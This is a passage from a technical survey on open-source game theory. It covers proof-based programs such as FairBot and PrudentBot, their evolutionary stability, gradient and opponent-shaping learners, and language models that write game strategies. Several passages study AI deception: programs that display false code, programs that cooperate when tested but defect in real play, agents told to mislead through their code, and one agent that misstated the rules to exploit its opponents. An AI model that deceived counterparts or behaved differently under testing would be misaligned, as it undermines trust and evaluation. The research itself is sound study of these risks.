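PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all five programs, but it is not the best in general. Barasz and colleagues describe a "TrollBot" that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 3 against it, while PrudentBot earns 1. Every program has some opponent that punishes it, so which program does best depends on the others present.

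### Proofs of limited length

The versions of FairBot and PrudentBot described so far search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Critch's version of FairBot stops after checking all proofs of up to k characters. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and it implies that two copies of his FairBot cooperate whenever k is large enough.

The result also covers pairs of different programs. Each program only has to cooperate whenever it can find a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent cooperates. This limit must grow with the length of the opponent's code. Programs written by different people in different languages can therefore cooperate, even if their limits differ. When k is too small, FairBot finds no proofs and defects. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how large k must be as an open problem.

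*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of limited proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The proofs settle 69 of the 78 pairings among 12 programs, counting each program against its own copy. An earlier Lean library, by A. M. Berns, covers programs that can search without limit.

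The match between DUPOC and CUPOD had been an open problem. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code produces CUPOD, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

The work also corrected an example from Critch and colleagues, a program called DIMCID that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. DIMCID defects against every program once k is large enough, including CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues had said it cooperates. A proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" would make DIMCID defect, and the statement is automatically true when DIMCID defects. A proof would therefore make the statement true, so Löb's theorem applies.

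The other nine pairings depend on an unsolved problem in logic. They involve programs that must prove that another program's search will fail, and no one knows whether such a proof can fit within the search's own length limit. PrudentBot faces the same problem. If the proof doesn't fit, a PrudentBot with limited proofs defects against its own copies and against FairBot. A PrudentBot without a limit could rely on a stronger proof system, but Duclaux and colleagues note that the only remedy for a limited one is a larger limit.

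### Running the opponent's code

A program can also predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever makes a move. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a variant of FairBot that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, some simulation in the chain eventually cooperates without running another. Each earlier program in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 99 at ε = 0.01. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is not too large. The limit is 2/3 with Oesterheld's payoffs, where T = 4, and 1/3 with T = 5.

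Cooper and colleagues note that simulation works even when code is too hard to interpret for proofs, as with large neural networks. With three players, however, each program has two others to simulate. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so at small ε the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same random numbers, which the programs use to agree on how deep the simulations go. Such programs can reach any payoffs that the players could achieve together and that give everyone more than the guaranteed minimum. The researchers also proved that simulation without shared random numbers cannot support every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem.

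Oesterheld showed that in two-player games, FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another, and that any two of them form an equilibrium. This requires adjusting PrudentBot to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with high enough probability, because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four.

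### Why selection does not preserve full defection

Critch and colleagues ask how populations of CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot would evolve. The invasion analysis below is original to this report, except where it cites a source. It applies the earlier definitions of stability to the payoffs in the table and at first assumes that reading code is reliable and carries no payoff penalty.

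DefectBot is not even neutrally stable. A FairBot earns 1 against a DefectBot, the same as DefectBots earn against each other, and 3 against another FairBot. If FairBots make up a share x of the population, they earn 1 + 2x on average and DefectBots earn 1, so FairBots have an advantage at any share above zero. In a population of 100 with payoff as fitness, a single FairBot has about a 10% chance of taking over, ten times that of a neutral mutant.

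In the repeated game, AllD is neutrally stable because a cooperative newcomer must risk a loss before it can recognize its own kind. Reading code removes that risk, as Robson's secret handshake did. Unlike the handshake, however, a program's code shows how it will act, so a program that defects against FairBot cannot mimic a cooperative one without displaying false code.

The same argument shows that no deterministic program that defects against its own copies is neutrally stable. Such a program, W, can be invaded by a mutant that defects when it reads W's code and cooperates when it reads its own. The mutant earns 3 from its copies and at least 1 from W. If W cooperates with the mutant, the mutant does better than W immediately. If W defects, the mutant does as well as W at first and better once it meets its own copies.

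Programs that make random choices can still be stable at poor outcomes. For example, one program tosses a coin when it meets its exact copy and defects against every other program. It earns 2.25 from its copies, while any other program earns at most 1 from it, so it is evolutionarily stable. CliqueBot would earn more than it, but only after reaching about 38% of the population. Changing the coin's odds can make any payoff above 1 and up to 3 stable. Selection therefore removes full defection from the outcomes allowed by the folk theorem, but it leaves outcomes that are almost as bad.

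### How FairBot gives way to defection

FairBot is neutrally stable. No opponent can earn more than 3 from it, and any program that earns 3 must cooperate with it, so FairBot earns 3 in return. But CooperateBot is one of its neutral mutants and can spread by chance. If c is the share of CooperateBot and the rest of the population is FairBot, a rare DefectBot earns

5c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 4c.

This is more than the residents' 3 when c is above one half. The path is the same as the one from TFT through AllC to AllD in the repeated game.

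DefectBot's advantage doesn't last under the replicator equation. Let a be the number of CooperateBots for each FairBot and d the number of DefectBots for each FairBot. Then, for some constant K,

d = K − 2a + 2 ln a.

DefectBots exploit only CooperateBots, so a falls as they spread. The logarithm then brings d back to zero from any starting point. If CooperateBot starts at 80%, DefectBot peaks at about 65% before it dies out, leaving roughly 93% FairBot and 7% CooperateBot. With TFT in the repeated game, by contrast, AllD was certain to win once AllC exceeded about 89%. DefectBot can take over only if FairBot is absent or if FairBot is lost by chance while rare. Even then, a new FairBot can start the return to cooperation.

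Duclaux and colleagues used the replicator equation to simulate competition among eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD and several that run the opponent's code against a third program. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, always with FairBot present. In 955 of them, CooperateBot also survived, along with a program that copies how its opponent treats CooperateBot. With their payoffs (T = 3, R = 2, P = 0, S = −1), DefectBot gains when CooperateBot makes up more than two thirds of the population. Two thirds is also the largest share CooperateBot had in any fully cooperative equilibrium they found.

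Full cooperation is less certain when the set of programs grows. When the researchers added two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one named program, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. Most of the others were still almost entirely defecting when the simulation ended. One of the trolls cooperates with DefectBot but defects against FairBot, so it helps DefectBot while FairBot is rare. The simulations have no mutation, so the cooperative mixtures they end in cannot drift further.

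### PrudentBot blocks one path and leaves another

CooperateBot cannot drift into a population of PrudentBots, because they defect against it and it earns 0. PrudentBot can also interrupt the path from FairBot to DefectBot. In a mixture of FairBot and CooperateBot, a rare PrudentBot earns 3 + 2c. This is more than the residents' 3 whenever any CooperateBots are present, and more than DefectBot's 1 + 4c as long as any FairBots remain. These payoffs support the suggestion by Critch and colleagues that PrudentBot might drive out CooperateBot and so make it harder for DefectBot to survive.

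The protection ends if PrudentBot is replaced. FairBot is a neutral mutant of PrudentBot and can replace it by chance, after which CooperateBot can drift in again. A steady supply of CooperateBots from mutation would make this replacement less likely, because PrudentBot earns 5 from each of them and FairBot earns only 3.

Another path is open even while PrudentBot is common. Take a copy of DefectBot with an extra comment in its code and call it Z. Now change PrudentBot so that it also cooperates with Z, whose exact text it recognizes. The altered program still defects against the ordinary DefectBot and still cooperates with PrudentBot and with its own copies. It therefore passes PrudentBot's tests and is a neutral mutant. If v is its share of the population and the rest are PrudentBots, a rare Z earns

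5v + 1(1 − v) = 1 + 4v,

and gains an advantage when v exceeds one half. This is the same threshold as for CooperateBot, because Z exploits the altered program just as DefectBot exploits CooperateBot.

Adding a test for this weakness would not help, because one could build the same exception around a different text. A stricter program might cooperate only after proving that its opponent never cooperates with a defector. Barasz and colleagues mention a program of this kind in their list of open problems. It would reject the altered PrudentBot, but to cooperate with its own copies, it would have to prove that they never cooperate with a defector either.

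How much this path matters depends on the mutation scheme. CooperateBot is one of the shortest possible programs, so random changes could easily produce it. The path through Z needs two matching mutants, Z itself and a program that contains Z's text. Random mutation would rarely produce such a pair, but a person could write both programs at once.

CliqueBot has no path of this kind. Every other program earns at most 1 from it, while its copies earn 3 from one another. It therefore has no neutral mutants and is evolutionarily stable against all other programs. In the repeated game without mistakes, no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable. CliqueBot is stable because it detects every change to the code, including harmless ones, but for the same reason it defects against every other cooperative program. If a large population is split between two versions of CliqueBot, the version that starts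 with more than half takes over.

### Search costs

Critch and colleagues suggest that the payoffs should include a penalty for searching for proofs. Suppose each search lowers the payoff by s. FairBots that make up a share x of a population of DefectBots then earn 1 + 2x − s, so they spread only when x exceeds s/2, and DefectBot becomes evolutionarily stable against FairBot. The grim trigger automaton had the same kind of threshold when each internal state carried a penalty.

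Deducting s from a program's payoff for each search also speeds up the loss of cooperation. CooperateBot needs no search, so it earns s more than FairBot in a population of FairBots and no longer has to spread by chance. PrudentBot needs two searches, so it earns s less than FairBot when CooperateBots are absent, but it makes up the difference once CooperateBots exceed a share of s/2. The altered PrudentBot runs the same searches as the original, so the deduction gives it no advantage and the path through Z still depends on drift.

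The size of s depends heavily on how a program searches. Checking every possible string takes time that grows exponentially with proof length. Critch and colleagues point out that two FairBots could stop almost at once if they began with the known proof that they cooperate. This shortcut doesn't help against DefectBot, because a failed search has to continue to its limit, so a lone FairBot among DefectBots runs the full search in every match. CliqueBot only has to compare two texts, so it needs a much smaller share of the population than FairBot to start spreading. If computation is heavily penalized, cooperation may therefore arise through CliqueBot, which excludes the most cooperators.

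The simulating program has a similar difficulty because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. On average, it earns 1 − ε per match and DefectBot earns 1 + 4ε. It can spread among DefectBots only if its share of the population exceeds ε/(2 − 3ε), which is 0.5% at ε = 0.01 and 5.9% at ε = 0.1. Lowering ε reduces this threshold but lengthens the chain of simulations.

### Unreadable code

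FairBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues note that it defects against "spaghetti code" it cannot analyse, even if that code would have cooperated. A CooperateBot with unreadable code earns 0 against FairBot, so it cannot drift into a FairBot population. This blocks some of the ways such a population could lose cooperation, but a short, readable CooperateBot is still neutral and can drift in.

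A fitness penalty for proof searches can also prevent cooperation from starting. If FairBot's limit of k characters is too short for its copies to prove that they will cooperate with one another, they defect and do no better than DefectBots. Without a penalty, such a FairBot is a neutral mutant of DefectBot, so k can drift upwards until the proofs fit and FairBot gains an advantage. With a penalty, selection removes FairBot before k gets that high.

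A program that simulates its opponent does not need to interpret the opponent's code, but it learns only how the opponent would treat the program itself. It would therefore cooperate with the altered PrudentBot without detecting that Z can exploit the altered PrudentBot.

### When the displayed code may not be the code that runs

Barasz and colleagues describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as one of the most artificial features of their model. Suppose a mutant displays FairBot's code but actually runs DefectBot. If each opponent detects the deception with probability q and then defects, the mutant earns

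5(1 − q) + 1q = 5 − 4q.

When q is below one half, a false FairBot earns more than the payoff of 3 that FairBots earn from one another, so it can invade directly, without a neutral mutant spreading first. PrudentBot has the same weakness, because its tests apply to the displayed code. CliqueBot does too, since a mutant that displays a perfect copy of its text can exploit it. These deceivers act like the mimics in Robson's model, and the population may return to defection in the same way.

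Duclaux and colleagues proved a more general result for undetectable deception. Suppose every player can replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move the player wants. The pure program equilibria then have the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing a program on sample opponents doesn't solve the problem if the program can tell a test from a real game, because it can cooperate in the test and defect in the real game.

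They also studied programs with partial information about their opponents. Each program received the probability that its opponent was each of the eight programs, and cooperated if the total probability of those it would cooperate with was high enough. The researchers measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. When the required probability was 80% and the information was based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

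This sharp threshold depends on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. The researchers assumed that proofs that a search has failed don't fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but some cautious programs could also cooperate at low transparency, though not at intermediate levels. The information in these experiments was also always true, and a program could not choose what its opponent learned about it, so the experiments measure the effect of vague information, not deliberate deception.

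## Policies learned by gradient descent

Training, usually by gradient descent, sets a neural network's parameters, which determine its policy, a strategy that gives the probability of each move. Training estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the player's payoff, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise it. A gradient learner therefore changes its policy in small steps and, apart from noise, stops changing where its payoff is flat. In evolutionary models, by contrast, mutation can produce a strategy quite unlike its parent, and neutral mutants can spread by chance. Whether two gradient learners end up cooperating thus depends on their starting policies and how payoffs change along the way, as well as on which policies are stable.

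### Why independent learners defect

An independent learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. In the one-round dilemma, a player who cooperates with probability p_1 against a partner who cooperates with probability p_2 earns

π_1 = 1 − p_1 + 4p_2 − p_1p_2.

The derivative of this payoff with respect to p_1 is −(1 + p_2), which is negative whatever the partner does, so two independent learners move toward defection from any starting point.

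Repetition makes tit-for-tat (TFT) possible, but new learners rarely learn it. An untrained policy cooperates about half the time after every history, so the partner's next move hardly depends on what the learner does now. Cooperating still loses 1.5 points and does little to make the partner cooperate, so both players drift toward defection before either has learned to reciprocate. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of independent learners in a repeated dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2. The average payoff was −1.98, even though the learners could respond to the last round and so could have played TFT.

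Policies that start out cooperative can still learn mutual defection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied standard reinforcement learning to several open language models playing against themselves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above the level for mutual defection and then drifted down to it.

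### When behaviour depends on both players' parameters

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied gradient learners whose behaviour can depend on each other's parameters. Their model is a continuous counterpart of programs that read each other's source code, without any proofs or simulations. In the simplest version, each player i chooses a number θ_i between −5 and 5 and cooperates in a one-round game with probability

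p_i = σ(θ_i + γθ_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 1/2 at zero. The coupling γ sets how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the partner's number, and at γ = 0 the behaviour does not respond.

Suppose player 1 raises θ_1 slightly. Its own chance of cooperating rises at the rate p_1(1 − p_1), and its partner's rises at the rate γp_2(1 − p_2). Multiplying each change by its effect on player 1's payoff gives the slope that player 1 follows:

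−(1 + p_2) p_1(1 − p_1) + (4 − p_1) γ p_2(1 − p_2).

The first term is the loss from cooperating more, and the second is the gain from the partner cooperating more. When θ_1 = θ_2 = 0, both probabilities are 1/2 and the slope is (−1.5 + 3.5γ)/4. It is positive when γ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. For general payoffs with R + T > P + S, the threshold is

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

Todorov and colleagues checked this by training players at 100 values of γ, with 20 random starts near the midpoint for each. Average cooperation crossed one half close to the predicted value of γ. It also did so in the other games they tried, including a harsher dilemma with T = 6 and P = 2, where the threshold is 5/7.

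The figure of 3/7 applies only near the midpoint. If both players cooperate with probability p, the slope is positive when

γ > (1 + p)/(4 − p).

The right-hand side rises from 1/4 near full defection to 2/3 near full cooperation. At γ = 0.3, for example, two players who start at the midpoint and stay equal become less cooperative until p reaches about 15%, where the slope is zero. At γ = 1, the two players always cooperate with the same probability because their formulas are identical. Each then earns 1 + 3p − p², which increases with p up to p = 1.

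### Reaching cooperation and being able to keep it

A positive slope does not guarantee an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues examined the corner θ_1 = θ_2 = 5, where both players almost always cooperate and earn about 3. At γ = 1.5, neither player gains by leaving it. At γ = 0.7, a player who switches to θ ≈ −4.7 earns roughly 3.96, because it cooperates only 23% of the time while its partner still cooperates 85% of the time. A gradient learner at the corner would not find this deviation, because γ is above 2/3, so the slope there still points, though only barely, toward more cooperation. A population in which mutants can take any value of θ would find it easily. Cooperation that looks stable among gradient learners can therefore fail under mutation, even with the same payoffs and policies.

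The reverse can happen too, with learners failing to reach cooperation that would be stable. Todorov and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with

p_i = σ(αθ_i + βθ_j + h),

where h is the output of a small neural network that has no slope at the midpoint. The ratio β/α now plays the part of γ. In one experiment, each player trained α, β and the network along with θ. Pairs that started at α = 1 and β = 1.5, above the threshold, reached high payoffs. Pairs that started at α = β = 0 did not reliably do so, although the same model could represent the cooperative policies.

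The formula explains the difference, because while the partner's β is zero, changing θ has no effect on the partner and cooperating only brings a loss. Each player would benefit from a partner with a high β, but the partner gains nothing by developing one. Even in the pairs with the better start, players had some incentive to weaken their coupling, because once the partner's θ is positive, a player that lowers its own β cooperates less without changing the number its partner reads. Any such weakening would have been slow in this experiment, because α and β had a learning rate one twentieth that of θ and all slopes are almost zero near full cooperation.

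In the simpler model, the players cannot change γ. Its result applies when a designer builds in a strong enough response to the partner and the players only have to adjust to it.

### Cooperation based on similarity

Players can also cooperate with far less information than a full set of parameters. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues gave each policy a single number, a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ.

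In their simplest example, each player picks a threshold and cooperates if the reported difference is at or below it. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If one player then lowers its threshold by a small amount x, the gap also grows by x, so its probability of cooperating falls by 2x and its partner's falls by x. With T = 4, the player gains about 2x from its own defections and loses about 3x from its partner's, so it does better to stay at 1.

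With T = 5, however, the gain is about 4x and full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The highest threshold that two players can sustain is 2/3, at which each cooperates two thirds of the time and earns 2.56. The coupling formula gives the same limit. The partner's cooperation falls half as fast as the player's own, so the coupling is 1/2, and (1 + p)/(4 − p) equals 1/2 at p = 2/3.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a folk theorem for these games. With a suitable measure of difference, one number is enough to support any outcome in equilibrium that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. They also proved that in symmetric games, if the measure meets some natural conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. The second theorem requires T + S = R + P, which the payoffs used here do not satisfy.

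The training experiments used a one-round dilemma in which cooperating is a complicated function that a neural network has to learn. Mutual cooperation gave a payoff of −1 and mutual defection −5. Two networks took turns training toward a best reply to each other. In all 26 runs from random starting points, they ended at or close to mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against exact copies of itself and against random policies. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of this preparation but soon unlearned some of this cooperation. Of these runs, 26 settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

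Oesterheld and colleagues call the failure to learn cooperation without preparation a bootstrapping problem. Cooperating only with similar policies is the best reply to a partner that already does so, but defecting is the best reply to any other partner. Training therefore moves neither network toward this kind of cooperation until the other has adopted it.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equilibrium for players who reason about similarity directly. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability b. With the payoffs used here, full cooperation is an equilibrium when b is at least 2/3, and full defection is one when b is at most 1/4. These are the same limits as for γ at the two extremes of Todorov and colleagues' model. When Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how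 similar their partner was, six defected fully at 0% similarity and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. None of the models was trained for the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether learners would come to respond this way.

### Transparent learners that unlearn reciprocity

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020), each learner can predict its partner's move in a one-round dilemma. A policy consists of four probabilities: the probability of making a prediction, and the probabilities of cooperating without a prediction, after predicting cooperation, and after predicting defection. One such policy closely resembles the simulating program that cooperates with its own copies.

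Independent learners still ended in mutual defection. Hutter then started them close to the cooperative program, with the three cooperative tendencies at about 95% and the chance of cooperating after a predicted defection at about 5%. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps. A partner that only approximates the cooperative program sometimes retaliates against predicted defections, and a player can avoid this by cooperating unconditionally. Both learners therefore relied less on prediction, which removed the reason to cooperate with them. Populations of TFT players lose cooperation in a similar way, by first shifting to AllC. In the error-free repeated game, that shift depends on drift, whereas here the learners' own payoffs favored the move toward unconditional cooperation.

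### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), changes what a learner maximizes. Let V_1 and V_2 be the two players' expected payoffs. An independent learner tries to raise V_1(θ_1, θ_2). A LOLA learner tries to raise

V_1(θ_1, θ_2 + Δθ_2), where Δθ_2 = η ∂V_2/∂θ_2.

Δθ_2 is the partner's next learning step, and η is its assumed size. This step depends on θ_1, because the partner's best direction depends on how player 1 behaves. If player 1 reciprocates a little more, the partner's gradient shifts toward cooperation, which player 1 counts as a benefit. Player 1 can therefore gain from reciprocating before the partner has learned to reciprocate. Methods that steer a partner's learning in this way are called opponent shaping.

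Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 in the repeated dilemma, compared with −1.98 for independent learners, and 81% of the policies they learned were consistent with tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins, and taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two points. LOLA pairs collected their own colour about 80% of the time when each learner had access to the other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to infer them from behaviour.

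LOLA assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each player expects the other to give way and does not adapt when the other tries to shape it. The false assumption did little harm in Hutter's dilemma, where pairs of LOLA learners earned about 29 of the 30 points available from mutual cooperation. It did more harm in Chicken, where two players drive toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. With an approximate version of LOLA and a large η, both players learned to drive straight, which is the worst outcome for both.

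Piche and colleagues adapted a later shaping method, Advantage Alignment, to language models. Reinforcement learning normally makes an action more likely if it turned out better for the agent than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies how well the agent has done recently by how good the action was for its partner. This builds reciprocity into the update, because training reinforces actions that help the partner after a good run and actions that hurt the partner after a bad one. The agents need access to their partners' rewards during training, but not afterwards.

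The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the repeated dilemma and two games about dividing items. In one of the division games, each player is dealt a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values the items more. Players have to exchange messages to work out who has the winning hand, and they can lie. Agents trained this way averaged about 42 points against copies of themselves, compared with 27.5 for agents from standard training and nearly 50 for agents trained to maximize the total. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. With a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

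Weis and colleagues trained networks to infer a partner's strategy during play. The networks learned to cooperate without any shaping term, but did so less reliably with the standard learning algorithm than with the other one the study tested. When two extortionate agents trained with the standard algorithm met, they moved toward cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

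The most recent method learns the update rule itself. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network called DUOS that updates an agent's policy after each 20-round match, using only the agent's own experience. It has no access to the partner's parameters or rewards. With the payoffs used here, two copies starting from random policies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches and in 99.8% by the end. Against an independent learner, DUOS cooperated only 16.4% of the time but got its partner to cooperate 92.9% of the time.

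Self-interest alone does not explain the cooperation between copies of DUOS, because training directly rewarded their joint success. In self-play, which made up 40% of initial training, each copy received credit for the average of the two payoffs. Copies from separate training runs also cooperated, so the behaviour does not depend on meeting an exact duplicate.

Different shaping methods often did badly together. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, two earlier methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, earned only about 1.4 points per round against each other, not much more than they would get from mutual defection. DUOS had the highest average, 2.18, but earned 2.93 against other DUOS learners. Like the handshake strategies, these learners can cooperate well with their own kind but poorly with others. The results may also be hard to reproduce. No code was public for Advantage Alignment in the repeated dilemma,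 so Lee and colleagues reimplemented it, and none of their six runs matched the published result.

### Opponents trained to exploit

Cooperation among learners that trained together is weak evidence of how they would fare against an opponent that trains specifically to exploit them. The studies tested resistance to exploitation in quite different ways.

| Study | Training partners | Later challenger | Result |
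|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | Another LOLA learner | A learner that anticipates LOLA's own update | Both earned less than two LOLA learners do |
| Hutter | LOLA or a similar method | Learners with other values of η | Mostly cooperation in the dilemma, but exploitation in Chicken |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Copies and random policies | The other network, training toward a best reply while both kept adapting | Partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs |
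| Piche and colleagues | Current and earlier versions of itself | A new agent trained against the frozen one | The new agent learned to cooperate |
| Weis and colleagues | Random memory-one strategies | A new agent trained against the frozen one | The new agent extorted it |
| Lee and colleagues | Copies, independent learners, AllC and AllD | Six rounds of new exploiters, each added to later training | In matching pennies, exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144 |

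Piche and colleagues' test is the most direct evidence that cooperation can survive a new exploiter. When they ran the same kind of training against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to take more than its share, sometimes by misstating the rules about which player valued the items more. Weak training alone therefore does not explain why the new agent failed to exploit the Advantage Alignment agents.

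The result from Weis and colleagues does not show that their final cooperators are exploitable, because it concerns an agent from an intermediate stage that had never trained against other learners. Lee and colleagues' improvement comes from a zero-sum game, in which players have no reason to cooperate. In the repeated dilemma, training against exploiters barely changed DUOS's tournament score, which was 2.18 with that training and 2.16 without it.

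These tests do not rule out an exploiter that training failed to find. Foerster and colleagues noted that a global search might exploit LOLA where gradient-based opponents could not. At the cooperative corner with γ = 0.7, for example, small changes in strategy bring no gain, so gradient-based training can miss a larger deviation worth almost a full point per game.

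## Language models as players and as authors of strategies

Mutation changes strategies at random, and gradient training changes them in small steps. A language model can write a complete strategy in one attempt, using the game theory in its training data. Researchers have studied models that choose every move themselves and models that write programs to play for them.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that language models choosing every move matched, and in some cases beat, the best of 240 classical strategies in a tournament like Axelrod's. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), collected almost 32,000 decisions by such models in evolutionary tournaments where the chance of the game ending after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%. TFT is an equilibrium at the first two settings but not at the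 third, where δ is 0.25. Programs written by a model are easier to study in large numbers, because researchers can run them repeatedly without querying the model again.

### Predicting moves from code

Players in an open-source game have to understand each other's programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability on 239 strategies from a public Python library. Language models read each strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Running the code gave the correct answers. The models were also tested on "masked" versions, which had no comments and uninformative class names, and "obfuscated" versions, in which random strings replaced nearly all names.

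OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct on the original code, 88.0% on the masked code and 84.2% on the obfuscated code. Names therefore contributed little to its predictions. Step-by-step reasoning made a much larger difference for some models. Mistral Small got 40.2% of these yes-or-no questions right when it answered immediately and 79.7% when it reasoned first. Models were less accurate on the 85 strategies that make random choices.

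The test covers only part of what a player needs to know. AllC, TFT and grim trigger all cooperate with a constant cooperator, so the correct answer is "yes" for all three. They differ only in how they respond to defection, so a model could score 100% without being able to tell TFT from AllC.

An agent built on newer language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, wrote some of the Lean proofs for Duclaux and colleagues' work.

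### Ten rounds of rewriting

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had pairs of Kimi-K2 agents compete over ten "meta-rounds". In each meta-round, an agent described a strategy in prose and then turned it into a Python program. The two programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, the coin-collecting game that Foerster and colleagues used. Each program received the other's code as an input. Between meta-rounds, the agents could study the opponent's previous program and the results so far.

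Each agent received one of three instructions. Payoff maximizers were told only to score as highly as possible. Cooperative agents also had to avoid deceiving or exploiting the opponent. Deceptive agents were free to mislead the opponent, including through how they wrote their code.

GPT-4o classified the resulting programs and found the most attempts at exploitation among deceptive agents. Only these agents wrote many programs designed mainly to mislead, yet they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. All three types generally did best against cooperative agents, who lost only a moderate amount of payoff to the other two types.

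The researchers also found that the opponent's code influenced each program's calculations most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. At the start, an agent has no earlier program to study, so it can use the opponent's code only by writing a program that analyses it during play. From the second meta-round on, the agent can itself read the opponent's previous program and write a reply. The agents kept reacting to each other in this way, and GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

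In the prisoner's dilemma, agents also found that simple variants of TFT worked well without code analysis, and their programs became less complex. This cannot fully explain the decline in code reading, which also occurred in the Coin Game, where programs mostly became more complex. Another likely reason is that automatic code analysis is fragile. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites a 2013 tournament of code-reading programs in which the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

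The later programs for the prisoner's dilemma therefore relied mainly on retaliation, as in the ordinary repeated game, and had the same weaknesses. Because matches always lasted ten rounds, a program could play TFT for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Against TFT, it would average 3.2 per round, while two TFT players would each average 3.

### Three types in a fixed payoff table

To see which type would win in the long run, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs from these contests into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over from every starting mixture. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. The researchers suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to program, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about positions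 and movement.

The agents could write any Python program, but this last step reduces all their programs to three types and nine average payoffs. The equation cannot add a fourth type or let a single successful program spread by itself. "Stable" means only that agents with the other two instructions earned less, on average, against the common type. The TFT variant that defects in the last round could invade a population of TFT players, but the table would average its payoff with those of every other program written under the same instruction.

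The averages come from ten runs per pairing, and the equation treats them as exact. If two types earn nearly the same, chance can determine which one appears to spread. Each type is an instruction to a model that rewrites its program as it learns about its opponent, so another model given the same instruction could produce different averages.

### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They did this because models asked for single moves can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in prose, and GPT-4o translated them all into Python.

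The researchers repeated this with three kinds of prompt. The direct prompt described the game. The self-critique prompt had the model criticize and rewrite its first answer. The scenario prompt described a situation, such as a trade negotiation, without using game-theory terms, and the model later adapted its plan to the game.

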